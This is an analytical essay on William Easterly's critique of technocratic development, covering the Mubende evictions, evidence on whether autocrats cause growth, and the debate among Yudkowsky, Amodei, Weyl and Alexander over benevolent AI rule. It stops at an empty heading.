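# William Easterly's The Tyranny of Experts and the critique of technocratic AI governance

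## The argument of The Tyranny of Experts and its critics

In *The Tyranny of Experts* (2014), the economist William Easterly argues that decades of foreign aid and expert planning have done so little to end poverty because poor countries are short of rights rather than expertise. By rights he means the political and economic freedoms that let people refuse, protest, trade and replace those who serve them badly. He criticizes technocracy, in which experts make most government decisions and the public, at most, judges the results. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have since made similar arguments, some against letting a well-meaning AI run human affairs, others against leaving the rules for AI to specialists. They tend to cite the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James C. Scott rather than Easterly, so the similarity doesn't prove that he influenced them.

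Easterly teaches at New York University and used to work for the World Bank. In *The Economics of International Development*, the printed text of a lecture he gave in London in late 2015, Easterly (2016) admits that for most of his career he held the view he now attacks. He calls this view the technocratic illusion, the belief that poverty is a purely technical problem that expertise can solve without politics. He had also worked on "shock therapy", the rapid switch to markets in the collapsing Soviet Union, which he now describes as coercive advice from outsiders, himself included, who knew nothing about Russia.

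### The evictions in Mubende

The book's first case is a mass eviction in Uganda. According to Easterly, farmers in the Mubende district were in church on 28 February 2010 when they heard gunfire. They went outside and found armed men burning their houses and crops and shooting their livestock. The men marched 20,000 farmers off land that their families had held for generations, to clear it for a forestry project that the World Bank had promoted. Easterly says that the day after the story reached the front page of the New York Times, the Bank promised an inquiry, which it never held.

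Other accounts support much of this but correct some details. In the New York Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *In scramble for land, group says, company pushed Ugandans out*, a witness remembers sitting in church that Sunday and hearing shots. Villagers also told the reporter that an eight-year-old child had burned to death in his home. But the figure of 20,000 seems to combine evictions from two districts over several years. Grainger and Geary (2011), in *The New Forests Company and its Uganda plantations*, a case study for the charity Oxfam, put the number at about 7,400 people in Mubende and at least 15,191 in neighbouring Kiboga, where the clearances ran from 2006 to July 2010. Some of the Mubende families said they had received their plots for a father's or grandfather's service in the British army. Many in Kiboga had lived there since the 1970s. Both groups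 had gone to court and won interim orders against eviction.

The London-based New Forests Company, which held the planting licence, said the residents were illegal encroachers on a forest reserve who had left peacefully and voluntarily. It denied that its staff took part and said the government had forbidden it to pay compensation. A government spokesman agreed that the settlers were illegal but deplored the violence, which he blamed on corrupt politicians and police officers.

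The World Bank's part was also less direct than Easterly suggests. Its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), put $7 million into a private equity fund, Agri-Vie, which held a stake in New Forests. IFC's *Summary of Proposed Investment* (2010) dates the approval to 26 May 2010 and the payment to 4 November, both after the February eviction. But the IFC approved the investment after its own mission had reported on the company in mid-March, a couple of weeks after the fires. According to Grainger and Geary, the IFC concluded that New Forests had met its resettlement standard "to the extent allowed by the Government". Its assessment left out Kiboga, where evictions were still under way when the IFC approved the money.

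When Oxfam published its findings, IFC (2011) committed to ensuring that New Forests carried out an independent review, on terms that the company would draft and the IFC and others would validate. The IFC did not promise an inquiry into its own conduct. In December 2011 representatives of the two communities, with help from Oxfam and the Uganda Land Alliance, complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the office that hears grievances about IFC projects. Easterly notes that CAO staff told him they had no mandate to investigate the World Bank itself. They could have reviewed the IFC's performance, but the communities chose the other route open to them, mediation with the company, so CAO (2012) did not judge the merits of the complaint.

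What followed fits Easterly's thesis rather well, though the ombudsman presents it as a success. CAO's *A Journey Toward Solutions* (2015) describes how the talks moved away from rights violations and reparation and toward "tangible financial and development benefits". The villagers could not obtain individual compensation. They formed cooperatives to receive the company's support and, under the Mubende agreement of July 2013, accepted the company's legal right to operate in the forest. Kiboga settled ten months later. The Mubende cooperative bought 500 acres in late 2013 and by early 2015 had allocated plots to over 200 households, in a community that had put its own size at 940. In Kiboga, where the community had claimed some 2,500 households, 100 had resettled.

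Opinions of the settlement differ. The ombudsman's case page, CAO's *Uganda*, records that both parties said they were satisfied at a meeting in August 2017. Campaigners at Witness Radio in Uganda say that the evicted families were offered very little compared with what they had owned, and the World Rainforest Movement says that the company and the Bank abandoned them. Oxfam, which had advised the villagers throughout, welcomed the agreements but noted that the mediation had not examined the IFC's role. Easterly was right on that point, since no one ever ruled on what the IFC owed the villagers. A few hundred families did get land, but as beneficiaries of a development programme, and their claim to the old land was never tested.

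### From known remedies to missing rights

Easterly argues that a lack of expertise is not what holds back development, because expert advice has changed little despite the last century's advances in expertise. He compares the *African Survey* of 1938, a 1,000-page report by the British colonial official Lord Hailey, with a 2005 United Nations report associated with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Against malaria, Hailey proposed spraying huts with pyrethrum, an insecticide, and the UN report proposed indoor spraying with pyrethroids, its synthetic relatives. Both also recommended correcting vitamin A deficiency and drilling more boreholes for clean water. Easterly concludes that experts already had the answers in 1938, and writes, "It did not work then and it's not working now."

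The three matching rows establish that ignorance of these remedies was not the obstacle, but they leave open what was, because a shortage of money, poor roads or too few nurses would produce the same table. The claim that the remedies are still not working is also too strong. Christian Bjørnskov, a Danish economist whose mostly admiring commentary appears in the same volume as Easterly's lecture, points to public health as the area where fairly small sums of aid have made a clear difference. He gives malaria, the first row of the table, as an example.

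Easterly thinks the obstacle is a lack of accountability. Customers can drive a bad private supplier out of business by going elsewhere, and citizens can punish a bad public one by protesting or voting. Where people can do neither, no one has a lasting reason to keep the well working or the clinic stocked. The best evidence he offers is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that democracies do not have famines. Drought-prone Botswana, a democracy since independence, has had none, while autocratic Ethiopia has had repeated famines. The example is a good one because famine relief is technically simple, and the two countries differ in whether rulers are punished for failing to provide it.

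A second strand of the argument comes from Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan a society is scattered among its members and that no one can gather it in one place. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Bjørnskov explains how it applies to aid. An agency sees a poor district, treats its poverty as a technical problem and designs a solution without the local knowledge needed to judge whether it suits the place. Past interventions make this worse because they have already distorted what people would have done on their own, and with it the evidence a planner would need.

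Easterly contrasts Hayek with Gunnar Myrdal, the Swedish economist with whom Hayek shared the 1974 Nobel Prize. The Mercatus Center's abstract of a review of *The Tyranny of Experts* describes Myrdal as the leading advocate of authoritarian development, meaning development that autocrats and their expert advisers impose without the consent of the people affected. Hayek stands for the development of free individuals. The contrast helps separate two easily confused objections to planners, that they may lack the knowledge to choose well for others and that they may lack the right to choose for them at all. Better data might in principle supply the missing knowledge, but it would not settle whether planners have the right to choose.

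On the question of right, Easterly reverses the inference economists draw from "revealed preference". If someone freely picks one option over another, economists infer that they expect to be better off with it. Easterly argues that if the Ugandan farmers had thought the forestry scheme would benefit them, no one would have needed guns to move them, so "obviously they were worse off".

This inference is too quick. The use of force shows that people refused the deal they were offered, but they can have several reasons for refusing. They may misjudge a project that would have made them richer, want a better price for one they think worthwhile, or stand to lose from something that benefits others much more, as when a town takes a strip of farmland for a sewer. In Mubende we know of the harm from other evidence. The people Oxfam interviewed had lost coffee, cattle and the money for school fees,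 and had received nothing in return. Without that evidence, the guns would be a surer sign that people did not consent than that they were harmed.

The villagers' consent to the 2013 settlement is also weak evidence that they did well. CAO's staff write that the villagers accepted less than they had first hoped for, at a time when no other workable route seemed to exist.

Easterly himself sometimes makes a moral claim for consent instead of treating it as evidence of welfare. When someone at the lecture raised slavery, he recalled its defenders' claim that slaves ate better than Africans who had escaped capture. Even if that were true, he said, it would not show that slavery had made the slaves better off, because choice has to be the foundation. This moral claim is stronger than the economics of revealed preference can support.

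### Ethiopia and the uses of advice

The last part of Easterly's argument is that expert advice can serve autocrats, who can welcome talk of goals and measurements because it fits any government, elected or not. Hailey wrote that political liberties were meaningless without a better foundation of social and economic progress, a view that suited a colonial power. Easterly sees the same reasoning in donors' praise for Meles Zenawi, who ruled Ethiopia until he died in 2012 and was an American and British ally in the war on terror. Bill Gates, whose foundation worked with the government, commended it in 2013 for setting clear goals and measuring results, and said that Meles had "made real progress in helping the people of Ethiopia". Easterly charges that donors were meanwhile financing a programme that moved farmers in Gambela off their land at gunpoint.

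Hugh Roberts, a former United Nations official who reviewed the book favourably for the Los Angeles Review of Books, recalls asking British aid officials in Ethiopia early in 2009 what they could say to the government about human rights. Meles's side had recently won local elections with over 99 percent, but the officials treated the question as irrelevant. Roberts also recalls that about six weeks into the Rwandan genocide of 1994, World Bank staff published a report on the country that urged budgetary and regulatory reforms. These cases show how completely a technical brief can keep politics out of a conversation, not that aid officials favoured dictators.

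Easterly concedes part of the defence. He told his audience that an agency working in Ethiopia can't publicly call for the dictator's overthrow, and that leaving this out of the lecture may have been unfair to Gates. But he objects that Gates and the World Bank are also very prominent voices in the worldwide debate about how countries develop, and that they stay silent about dictatorship there too. He points out that the Bank's charter bars it from discussing political systems.

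### The critics

The sharpest review came from inside the World Bank, the institution Easterly attacks. On the Bank's Development Impact blog, a reviewer complained that the book was vague about what rights are and quoted its nearest thing to a definition, a list: freedom from seizure of one's person or property, freedom to assemble and to trade, and freedom to replace bad providers of public or private services. That definition is serviceable. The harder problem is that rights can conflict. The reviewer cited research showing that guaranteeing migrants the same minimum wage as natives reduces the number who get to migrate. Easterly did not address this problem in the lecture, and his list doesn't establish which right should yield.

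The same reviewer thought the charge that development agencies neglect rights was at odds with reality, given their work on land titles, women's rights and regulations that hold back small businesses. Sarah Chayes (2014) made a related point in her *Book Review* for the Wall Street Journal. Support for grass-roots groups and democratisation had grown sharply since the 1990s, she argued, and Easterly had missed both the change and the problems it ran into, such as local groups that answer to their donors instead of their members. His remarks about the Bank's charter are a partial reply, since they explain why an agency might push for property titles and stay quiet about elections. But they don't answer Chayes's point, because many of the donors she has in mind do talk about elections.

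Easterly declines to say whether agencies should leave every country that abuses rights. The blog's reviewer doubted that isolating North Korea and Cuba had done much for their democracy, and asked why the next dollar should go to political rights rather than to schools or roads. "I am one expert who refuses to give an action plan," Easterly said in London, adding that the world has a surplus of them. He cited a study by World Bank researchers in which 31 percent of the Bank's "knowledge products" had never been downloaded and 87 percent had never been cited. He took "never cited" to mean that nobody had read them, which can't be right if 69 percent had been downloaded. Instead of a plan, he recommends advocacy, like the moral campaigns that helped to end slavery and segregation.

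Easterly's refusal to offer a plan is consistent with his view that outsiders lack the knowledge to plan. But when the audience pressed him, he committed to a rule that aid should never work through an oppressive dictator, and he suggested scholarships as a form of help that leaves the recipient in charge. He had no objection to giving a mosquito net to someone who wants one. The rule about dictators is drastic. Roberts said aid to Ethiopia was about half the government's budget, and Easterly did not say what would happen to the people who depended on whatever part of it reached them.

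Duncan Green of Oxfam liked the book's premise and conclusions but little of the argument between them. In *Development by Way of Rights* (2014), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development, he objected that Easterly's rights always belong to individuals. The book leaves out trade unions, women's movements, indigenous movements and the United Nations, which Green credits with doing more for human rights in recent years than any other institution. He also called the treatment of East Asia's fast-growing autocracies "desperate stuff". Unlike Easterly, he concluded that aid, done well, can support poor people's struggles for their rights.

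Green works for an aid organisation, but the book's opening case supports his point here. The Mubende families got what they eventually did by acting together, through elected negotiators and a cooperative, with a lawyer whom Oxfam paid. Easterly moved some way toward Green's view in the lecture. He praised the wave of popular protest in Africa, which is collective by nature, and said that outsiders could support efforts that local people lead.

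Bjørnskov thinks Easterly is not critical enough of aid. Studies often find that projects help households or regions, while studies of whole countries find no effect on growth. Bad projects and violated rights could explain this only if their harm cancelled out the benefits of all the good projects, which Bjørnskov doubts. He points instead to aid's side effects. Aid money can push up the exchange rate and hurt exporters. It also frees a government from needing its citizens' taxes, and so from having to listen to them. He cites work by the political scientist Amanda Licht, who found that aid helps dictators stay in office longer but does not help reasonably democratic governments do so. Easterly touched on this when he told the audience that outside money lets dictators ignore pressure at home. The point strengthens his case more than he seems to have noticed, because it would apply even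 to projects that every villager wanted.

### Africa after 2012, and *Violent Saviors*

Easterly ended the lecture hopefully, counting 31 dictators and 2 democratically elected leaders in Africa in 1988, and 19 dictators and 12 elected leaders in 2012. These totals fall well short of the continent's 50-odd countries, and Easterly doesn't explain in the printed lecture which leaders he left out. Bjørnskov, counting differently, found 20 African countries democratic enough to change governments peacefully and 34 that were not. Still, few would dispute that Africa became more democratic over those years, and Easterly welcomed Burkina Faso's election of late 2015 as its first democratic one after decades of dictatorship.

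Soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's elected president, Roch Kaboré, in January 2022, and a second coup that September brought Captain Ibrahim Traoré to power. Officers also took over in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Guinea and Sudan in 2021, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. But in 2024 voters in Senegal, Ghana and Botswana turned out their governing parties. The coups don't refute the claim that rights bring development, but they do count against Easterly's confidence that the trend toward democracy was set. The soldiers in Burkina Faso justified the January coup by the elected government's failure to contain a jihadist insurgency. Voters there could hold a failing government accountable by replacing it, but that power did not protect the democratic system.

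Easterly (2025) relies less on such trends in his next book, *Violent Saviors*, published that November. He goes back almost four centuries to the arguments Western powers used to justify conquest, and holds that development is not really development unless everyone has the right to consent to it. According to The Daily Economy's *'Violent Saviors'*, a sympathetic review, the book's main contrast is between Adam Smith, who stood for voluntary trade, and the French philosopher Condorcet. Easterly attributes to Condorcet a "Development Right of Conquest", the idea that a more advanced nation may rule another's land if it claims it can put the land to better use. Ugandan officials and a forestry company made a similar claim about Mubende.

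Making consent the test fixes the weak point in the earlier argument, because Easterly no longer has to infer from the use of force that the farmers ended up poorer. A scheme imposed on people without their consent fails the test even if it makes them richer. But the argument now persuades only those who already value self-determination at least as much as material gain. Almost any road, dam or forest also has someone who objects to it, so if everyone must have the right to consent, Easterly still has to say whether one landowner can stop a project that the rest of the district wants.

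## Can a benevolent autocrat be recognised? The evidence from economic growth

East Asia is the obvious objection to Easterly's thesis that poverty comes from a shortage of rights. China, Singapore and South Korea grew faster and for longer than almost any democracy, under rulers whom voters could not remove. Economists use the term "benevolent autocrat" for an unelected ruler who gets the credit for high economic growth, whatever the ruler's motives.

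*Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011), a working paper that came out before the book, quotes prominent defenders of benevolent autocracy. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in 2010 that a reasonably enlightened one-party state, such as China's, can impose policies that are necessary but politically difficult. The economist Gary Becker argued that visionaries can achieve more when no legislature, court or free press stands in their way, citing Deng Xiaoping's decision to open Chinese farming to private incentives. Becker conceded that bad autocrats can also do more damage. In 2008 the World Bank-sponsored Growth Commission studied thirteen countries that had grown fast for at least 25 years and concluded that such growth "requires strong political leadership". By Easterly's count, only one of the thirteen, Japan, was a democracy.

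As the World Bank blog's reviewer explains it, Easterly objects that admirers of China's autocrats use the level of autocracy to explain a change in growth. China was still an autocracy after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but its people had much more political and economic freedom than before, and the boom may have been a response to that change. This is a fair point, but Becker could accept it and answer that Deng, a capable autocrat, granted the freedom. To get further, we need to know whether individual rulers cause growth at all, and whether anyone can tell which ones do.

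### Leaders who died in office

Comparing growth before and after a change of ruler is misleading, because recessions help to bring rulers down. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office after the Second World War, either naturally or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries.

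Growth shifted more around leaders' deaths than at other times. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken moved the dates back by five or six years as a check. From the size of the extra shift, they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where they ruled without parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

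This study is the best evidence that individual autocrats matter, and it counts against the book's claim that "the data show little evidence that leaders matter for growth rates". The World Bank's reviewer complained that Easterly did not mention it. The omission is odd, since he discussed the study at length in a 2011 paper and called it some of the most important and careful evidence on the subject.

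Still, Jones and Olken's findings give limited support to the case for autocrats. Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. In two of their most striking cases, growth improved once the ruler was gone. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. China's grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. The test also shows only that autocrats differ in quality, so a donor can't use it to judge whether a particular autocrat is worth backing.

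### Why successful autocrats seem common

Easterly's 2011 paper starts from two facts that most researchers then accepted. Autocracies and democracies grew at about the same rate on average, but growth varied much more among autocracies. Most of the fastest-growing and most of the slowest-growing countries will therefore be autocracies.

If good and bad rulers caused this wide spread, growth should be fairly steady during each ruler's term and change when a new one takes over. Easterly found more variation within terms than between rulers. In one version of Jones and Olken's data, the standard deviation of growth was 5.1 percentage points from year to year under the same autocrat and 3.3 between autocrats. Even the 3.3 is mostly due to luck, which makes averages over short terms differ. When Easterly simulated a world in which leaders had no effect, the standard deviation between them was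 still 2.9.

He summarises these results more confidently than they warrant. When he kept only the 75 countries with complete records, the standard deviation between autocrats rose to 6.5 points, against 3.5 in the simulation. In every version, he could also reject the hypothesis that leaders have no effect. It is safer to conclude that a good year under an autocrat is a poor predictor of the next. The correlation between one year's growth and the next within a term was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Observers have often ignored this, as when they declared Chile under Augusto Pinochet a growth miracle for 1977 to 1981 and again for 1984 to 1989, despite a financial crisis and a severe contraction in between.

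Easterly's explanation for the popularity of benevolent autocrats is more persuasive. It starts with people confusing the probability that a big success is an autocracy with the probability that an autocracy is a big success. Of 102 developing countries, ten were big successes, growing by more than 4 percent a year per head from 1960 to 2008, and nine of those ten were autocracies. But 89 of the 102 countries were autocracies, so an autocracy had only a 10 percent chance of being a big success, almost exactly the rate for the whole group. The ten worst performers were all autocracies too.

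People also hear much more about the successes. From 1960 to 2008 the New York Times ran an average of about 42,000 stories on each highly successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one. China's size must account for some of that gap, but a reader forming an impression of autocrats is unlikely to correct for it. People also give leaders too much credit. In one experiment that Easterly cites, researchers picked leaders at random for groups of different sizes that had to coordinate. Group size determined how well the groups did, but observers attributed the results to leadership. As Easterly acknowledges, these biases would make people believe in benevolent autocrats even if there were none, but they don't show that there are none.

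### How much credit a growth record deserves

Growth figures for poor countries are often unreliable. The World Bank's reviewer was struck by the book's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2003, where one standard dataset shows the economy growing by 3 percent and another shows it shrinking by 10 percent. Across sub-Saharan Africa, the two datasets differ by an average of 3.4 percentage points for a given country and year, more than twice the effect on growth that Jones and Olken estimate for a leader who is one standard deviation better.

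Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, asked how much of a growth record one can credit to the leader once all this noise is taken into account. They accepted Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter and borrowed a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. First they removed whatever growth a country's whole region had in common that year. They treated the remainder as a sum of three parts:

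growth = leader effect + country effect + noise

The country effect covers lasting influences such as institutions and geography. Noise covers luck and measurement error, and changes every year. The simulations used standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders, 1 point for countries and 5 points for yearly noise, close to those found in real data.

A simplified example, with no data on the country's other leaders, illustrates the method. Suppose a ruler has been in power for ten years and growth has averaged 3 points above the norm. The share of this record to credit to the ruler is the variance of leader effects divided by the variance of everything that could have produced the record. Variances are squared standard deviations, and averaging over ten years divides the variance of the noise by ten:

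1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5²/10) = 2.25 / (2.25 + 1 + 2.5) = 0.39

The best estimate of the ruler's contribution is therefore 0.39 × 3, or about 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.39), also about 1.2 points. The 95 percent range is roughly −1.2 to 3.5 points, so even after a decade of excellent growth, the ruler may have reduced growth.

A longer record helps less than one would expect. With thirty years of the same growth, the estimate rises to about 1.7 points, but the range still includes zero because nothing in the record separates a good ruler from a lucky country. Still, on these assumptions, even the ten-year record implies about an 84 percent chance that the ruler is better than average, so the lack of statistical significance is not in itself a reason to treat all rulers alike.

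The full method also uses growth under the country's other leaders to estimate the country effect. Easterly and Pennings applied it to 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years. Only 44 had an effect distinguishable from zero, 26 of them good and 18 bad. In the simulations, where the true effects are known, crediting leaders with average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that no leader had any effect gave an error of 1.5 points, and the best method only reduced this to 1.3.

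Two of the three standard cases, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Park Chung Hee of South Korea, are on the list of significantly good leaders, with estimated contributions of 2.1 and 1.8 percentage points a year. Deng is not, because China's growth was very noisy and was also high under most of its other leaders. Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia, whom donors praised warmly, is also missing. The list does include Guillermo Rodríguez Lara of Ecuador, in third place, and several Japanese prime ministers. Leaders of established democracies make up 16 of the 44 leaders on the list, somewhat more than their share of the sample.

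Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks first, at 3.3 points. Easterly and Pennings count him as evidence for the benevolent autocrat hypothesis because Botswana's average democracy score falls below their cutoff for an established democracy. But in his London lecture, Easterly used Botswana as an example of a democracy that avoids famine, and the country can't be evidence for both autocracy and democracy.

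Even the confirmed cases are confirmed only in hindsight. Lee's estimate is precise because the data cover his thirty years in power and a long period without him, neither of which a donor had in 1975. Using different growth data often changes the names on the list. A leader's estimate also includes the effects of his ministers' work. Emílio Médici of Brazil ranks eighth for a boom that people often attribute to his finance minister.

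Easterly and Pennings admit that the method also gives too little credit to leaders who change a country permanently, and they name Deng as a possible example. If his reforms also produced the growth under his successors, comparing him with them makes his own contribution look smaller. The results were much the same overall when they compared leaders only with earlier ones, but China's noisy data would still make Deng hard to judge.

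### Are bad autocrats more common than good ones?

Easterly and Pennings show how hard it is to pick out the good autocrats. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, asked whether there are more of them than chance would produce. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they tested whether growth under each of 661 autocrats differed significantly from the overall average. Chance alone should put about 2.5 percent of autocrats significantly above the average and another 2.5 percent significantly below it. They found 3.3 percent above, which chance could easily explain, and 6.8 percent below, which is hard to attribute to chance.

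They also checked how growth changed when these rulers took power. It fell by roughly 7 to 10 points when the bad ones arrived. They found no significant change for the good ones and concluded that such rulers mostly "ride the wave" of growth that had already begun. That conclusion is too confident, because the test was imprecise enough that it could have missed a large improvement. Growth rose by an estimated 3 to 6 points when the good autocrats arrived, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points.

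The excess of bad autocrats that Rizio and Skali found is harder to explain, since noise should hide good and bad rulers equally. But it depends on what the autocrats are compared with. Rizio and Skali compared them with the average for all countries, whereas Easterly and Pennings compared them with their own regions and their own countries' other leaders. Among the leaders from outside the established democracies whose effects on growth Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero, 15 were good and 13 bad. An autocrat in a region where every country grew slowly could easily look bad in the first study and ordinary in the second.

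### Personal rule, party rule and democracy

Later work has strengthened the case that leaders matter. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a different test to separate leaders' effects from chance and again found significant effects, particularly outside democracies. According to UChicago News, the effect was about 1.5 points of growth per standard deviation, the same as Jones and Olken's estimate. The book's statement that there is little evidence for such effects now looks wrong. Easterly's later position, that leaders matter but we can rarely tell which ones, fits the evidence much better.

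Research on democracy and average growth has moved in Easterly's favour. The 2011 paper treated it as settled that democracy had no robust effect on average growth. Rizio and Skali describe an emerging consensus that democracy raises growth, citing one study that puts the gain from a switch to democracy at about 1 percentage point a year and another that puts it at 1 to 1.7 points.

But growth also differs between types of autocracy. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data going back to 1789 and found that single-party autocracies grew faster than monarchies and personalist regimes, in which power belongs to one individual more than to a party or other institution. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared eight sets of GDP data, eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personalism. Whenever autocracies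 grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. They link this shortfall to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. They could not distinguish the growth of more institutionalised dictatorships from that of democracies. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, whether personalist regimes show a growth penalty depends on how personalism is measured.

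This is awkward for both sides. Friedman and Becker praised autocrats for being free of constraints, but the least constrained rulers seem to do worst. Rizio and Skali discuss a theory that would explain why, in which an autocrat has reason to promote growth if the elite around him is secure enough to remove him when he fails. Good results may then come from a check on the ruler instead of from his benevolence. The difficulty for Easterly is that a party committee can provide this check without an electorate. If dictatorships with strong institutions do grow as fast as democracies, growth may require some accountability but not the political rights he has in mind.

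Growth is a narrow measure of how well a ruler has treated people. Easterly and Pennings note that many of history's "Great Men" are almost as famous for tyranny as for their economic achievements. Rizio and Skali looked at public spending on education and found more autocrats with unusually low spending than chance predicts, but not more with unusually high spending. Neither growth nor education spending measures how many dissidents were imprisoned or how many farmers were driven off their land. Under Easterly's argument from consent, those evictions would be wrong even if the ruler who ordered them had a growth record as good as Lee's.

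## The case against rule by a benevolent AI, from 2019 to 2026

Human autocrats die, favour their friends and often don't know what is happening in their own countries. Some people who work on AI have imagined a ruler without these failings. Benevolent AI rule means that AI systems hold decisive power and use it for people's good. Such rule would depend on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend.

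### Extrapolated wishes and AI finance ministers

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for what he called a Friendly AI. According to the page of the same name on LessWrong, the web forum he founded, the AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converged. Yudkowsky did not want programmers simply to write down what they took human desires to be.

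Easterly's standard is what people actually choose, while Yudkowsky's is what they would choose if they were wiser. In a case like Mubende, where the farmers refused to leave, an AI following Yudkowsky's standard could move them anyway if it predicted that better-informed farmers would have agreed. It might instead predict that people would want no one moved without their actual consent. Yudkowsky allowed for such surprises, writing in a June 2004 mailing-list message that extrapolated humankind might "choose to write some code other than an FAI", meaning a Friendly AI. The theory therefore leaves open whether an AI would rule at all, but a prediction, rather than a vote, would decide the question.

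Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to Easterly's subject in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. He credits human planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as an industrial policy of export-led growth, and thinks it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could do as well or better. In his "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from AI-enabled economic decisions. He asks how to get their governments to adopt such advisers "while respecting the principle of self-determination", and expects some to be enthusiastic and others sceptical.

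This is a proposal for AI advice, not AI rule. Amodei doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem" of running an economy without market prices, and he thinks governments should not hand economic policy over to one even if it could. He also thinks it would be wrong to coerce people who opt out of AI's benefits.

Easterly would still object that governments decide whether to adopt the AI advisers, so a dictator could appoint an AI finance minister without consulting anyone. Amodei treats corruption and weak institutions as obstacles that AI-driven plans must take into account, whereas Easterly considers unaccountable government the main cause of poverty. The East Asian record is also weaker evidence for planners than Amodei suggests, because Easterly and Pennings could confidently attribute little of a country's growth to its leader, let alone to a minister.

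Amodei comes closer to benevolent AI rule when he speculates about a time when most people can no longer earn a living. One possibility he mentions is an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He adds that every such idea has many possible problems.

### Weyl's genius dictator

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), the economist Glen Weyl compares AI alignment with the search for a good dictator. Like Easterly, he criticizes technocracy, though he does not mention Easterly. He cites Hayek and calls James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a study of failed grand state schemes, perhaps the definitive treatment of the subject.

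Weyl argues that formal models must simplify, and that their designers, who come from a narrow part of society, tend to leave out whatever they have never had to notice. People outside that group have the missing information, but it reaches the designers too late and can't be conveyed through the votes, likes and survey answers that designers collect from the public. Weyl notes that experts use richer channels, such as seminars and papers, to communicate with one another.

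Weyl's examples include the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, the planned city of Brasília, and the "shock therapy" in eastern Europe that Easterly had worked on. The famine is the most contentious example because Weyl treats it mainly as a failure of information, while historians disagree about how far Stalin intended it.

Weyl then applies the argument to AI. Even a "good" AI is a formal system that a small group builds according to its own conception of the good. If some of the information needed to do good can't be expressed in that group's language, alignment is "inherently insoluble on the terms in which it has been posed". He likens alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", or how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. He argues that most democrats would reject that question and judge a dictator's friendliness mainly by how much power she gave up. Weyl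 wants institutions that stop any small group or any AI from holding hugely disproportionate power. He also wants AI systems to be legible, so that the people who deal with them can understand their goals and how they fail.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the famous failures don't fit Weyl's own definition of technocracy. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no formal training in planning, and Brasília's architect never tested his design against a control village. Alexander then described compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation, America's interstate highways and the Covid lockdowns in the same hostile vocabulary, as schemes that experts forced on an unwilling public. He added climate change as a case in which the public overruled the experts. He argued that this vocabulary makes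 good decisions sound as foolish as bad ones.

Alexander also defended fixed rules as a guard against bias. Anyone can inspect a short algorithm for drawing electoral districts, and it can favour one party only slightly, much less than politicians can favour their own side when they draw the map by hand.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had known too little about the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky that his essay criticised. He said that he designs mechanisms for a living and objects only to adopting them without public argument. But he disputed the examples, writing that calling desegregation technocratic ignores decades of activism and that Taiwan did better against Covid than any other country. Audrey Tang, whom Silicon Valley's rationalist movement had repelled, helped lead Taiwan's response.

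Desegregation seems to me a poor example for Alexander for another reason. The judges were experts, but they were enforcing rights that local majorities denied to Black children, and Easterly counts the campaign against segregation among his models. Vaccination is a better example, because governments imposed it despite mass protests and it worked. But voters could remove those governments and courts could overrule them. His cases support giving experts considerable power under supervision, but they are little evidence about a ruler no one can supervise. Alexander passed over Weyl's section on AI, which he thought much worse than the rest, and Weyl's reply on the subject only referred readers to other work.

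An earlier reply on LessWrong, *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, did address the section on AI. It corrected Weyl by noting that Yudkowsky had proposed to extrapolate the wishes of all humankind, not just those of the rationalists. It also argued that an aligned superintelligence could design better institutions than any human could, and would not need to be legible because we would know the goals we had given it. But Weyl worries about what the designers leave out, and knowing the goals they supplied doesn't reveal that.

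### What an AI planner could know

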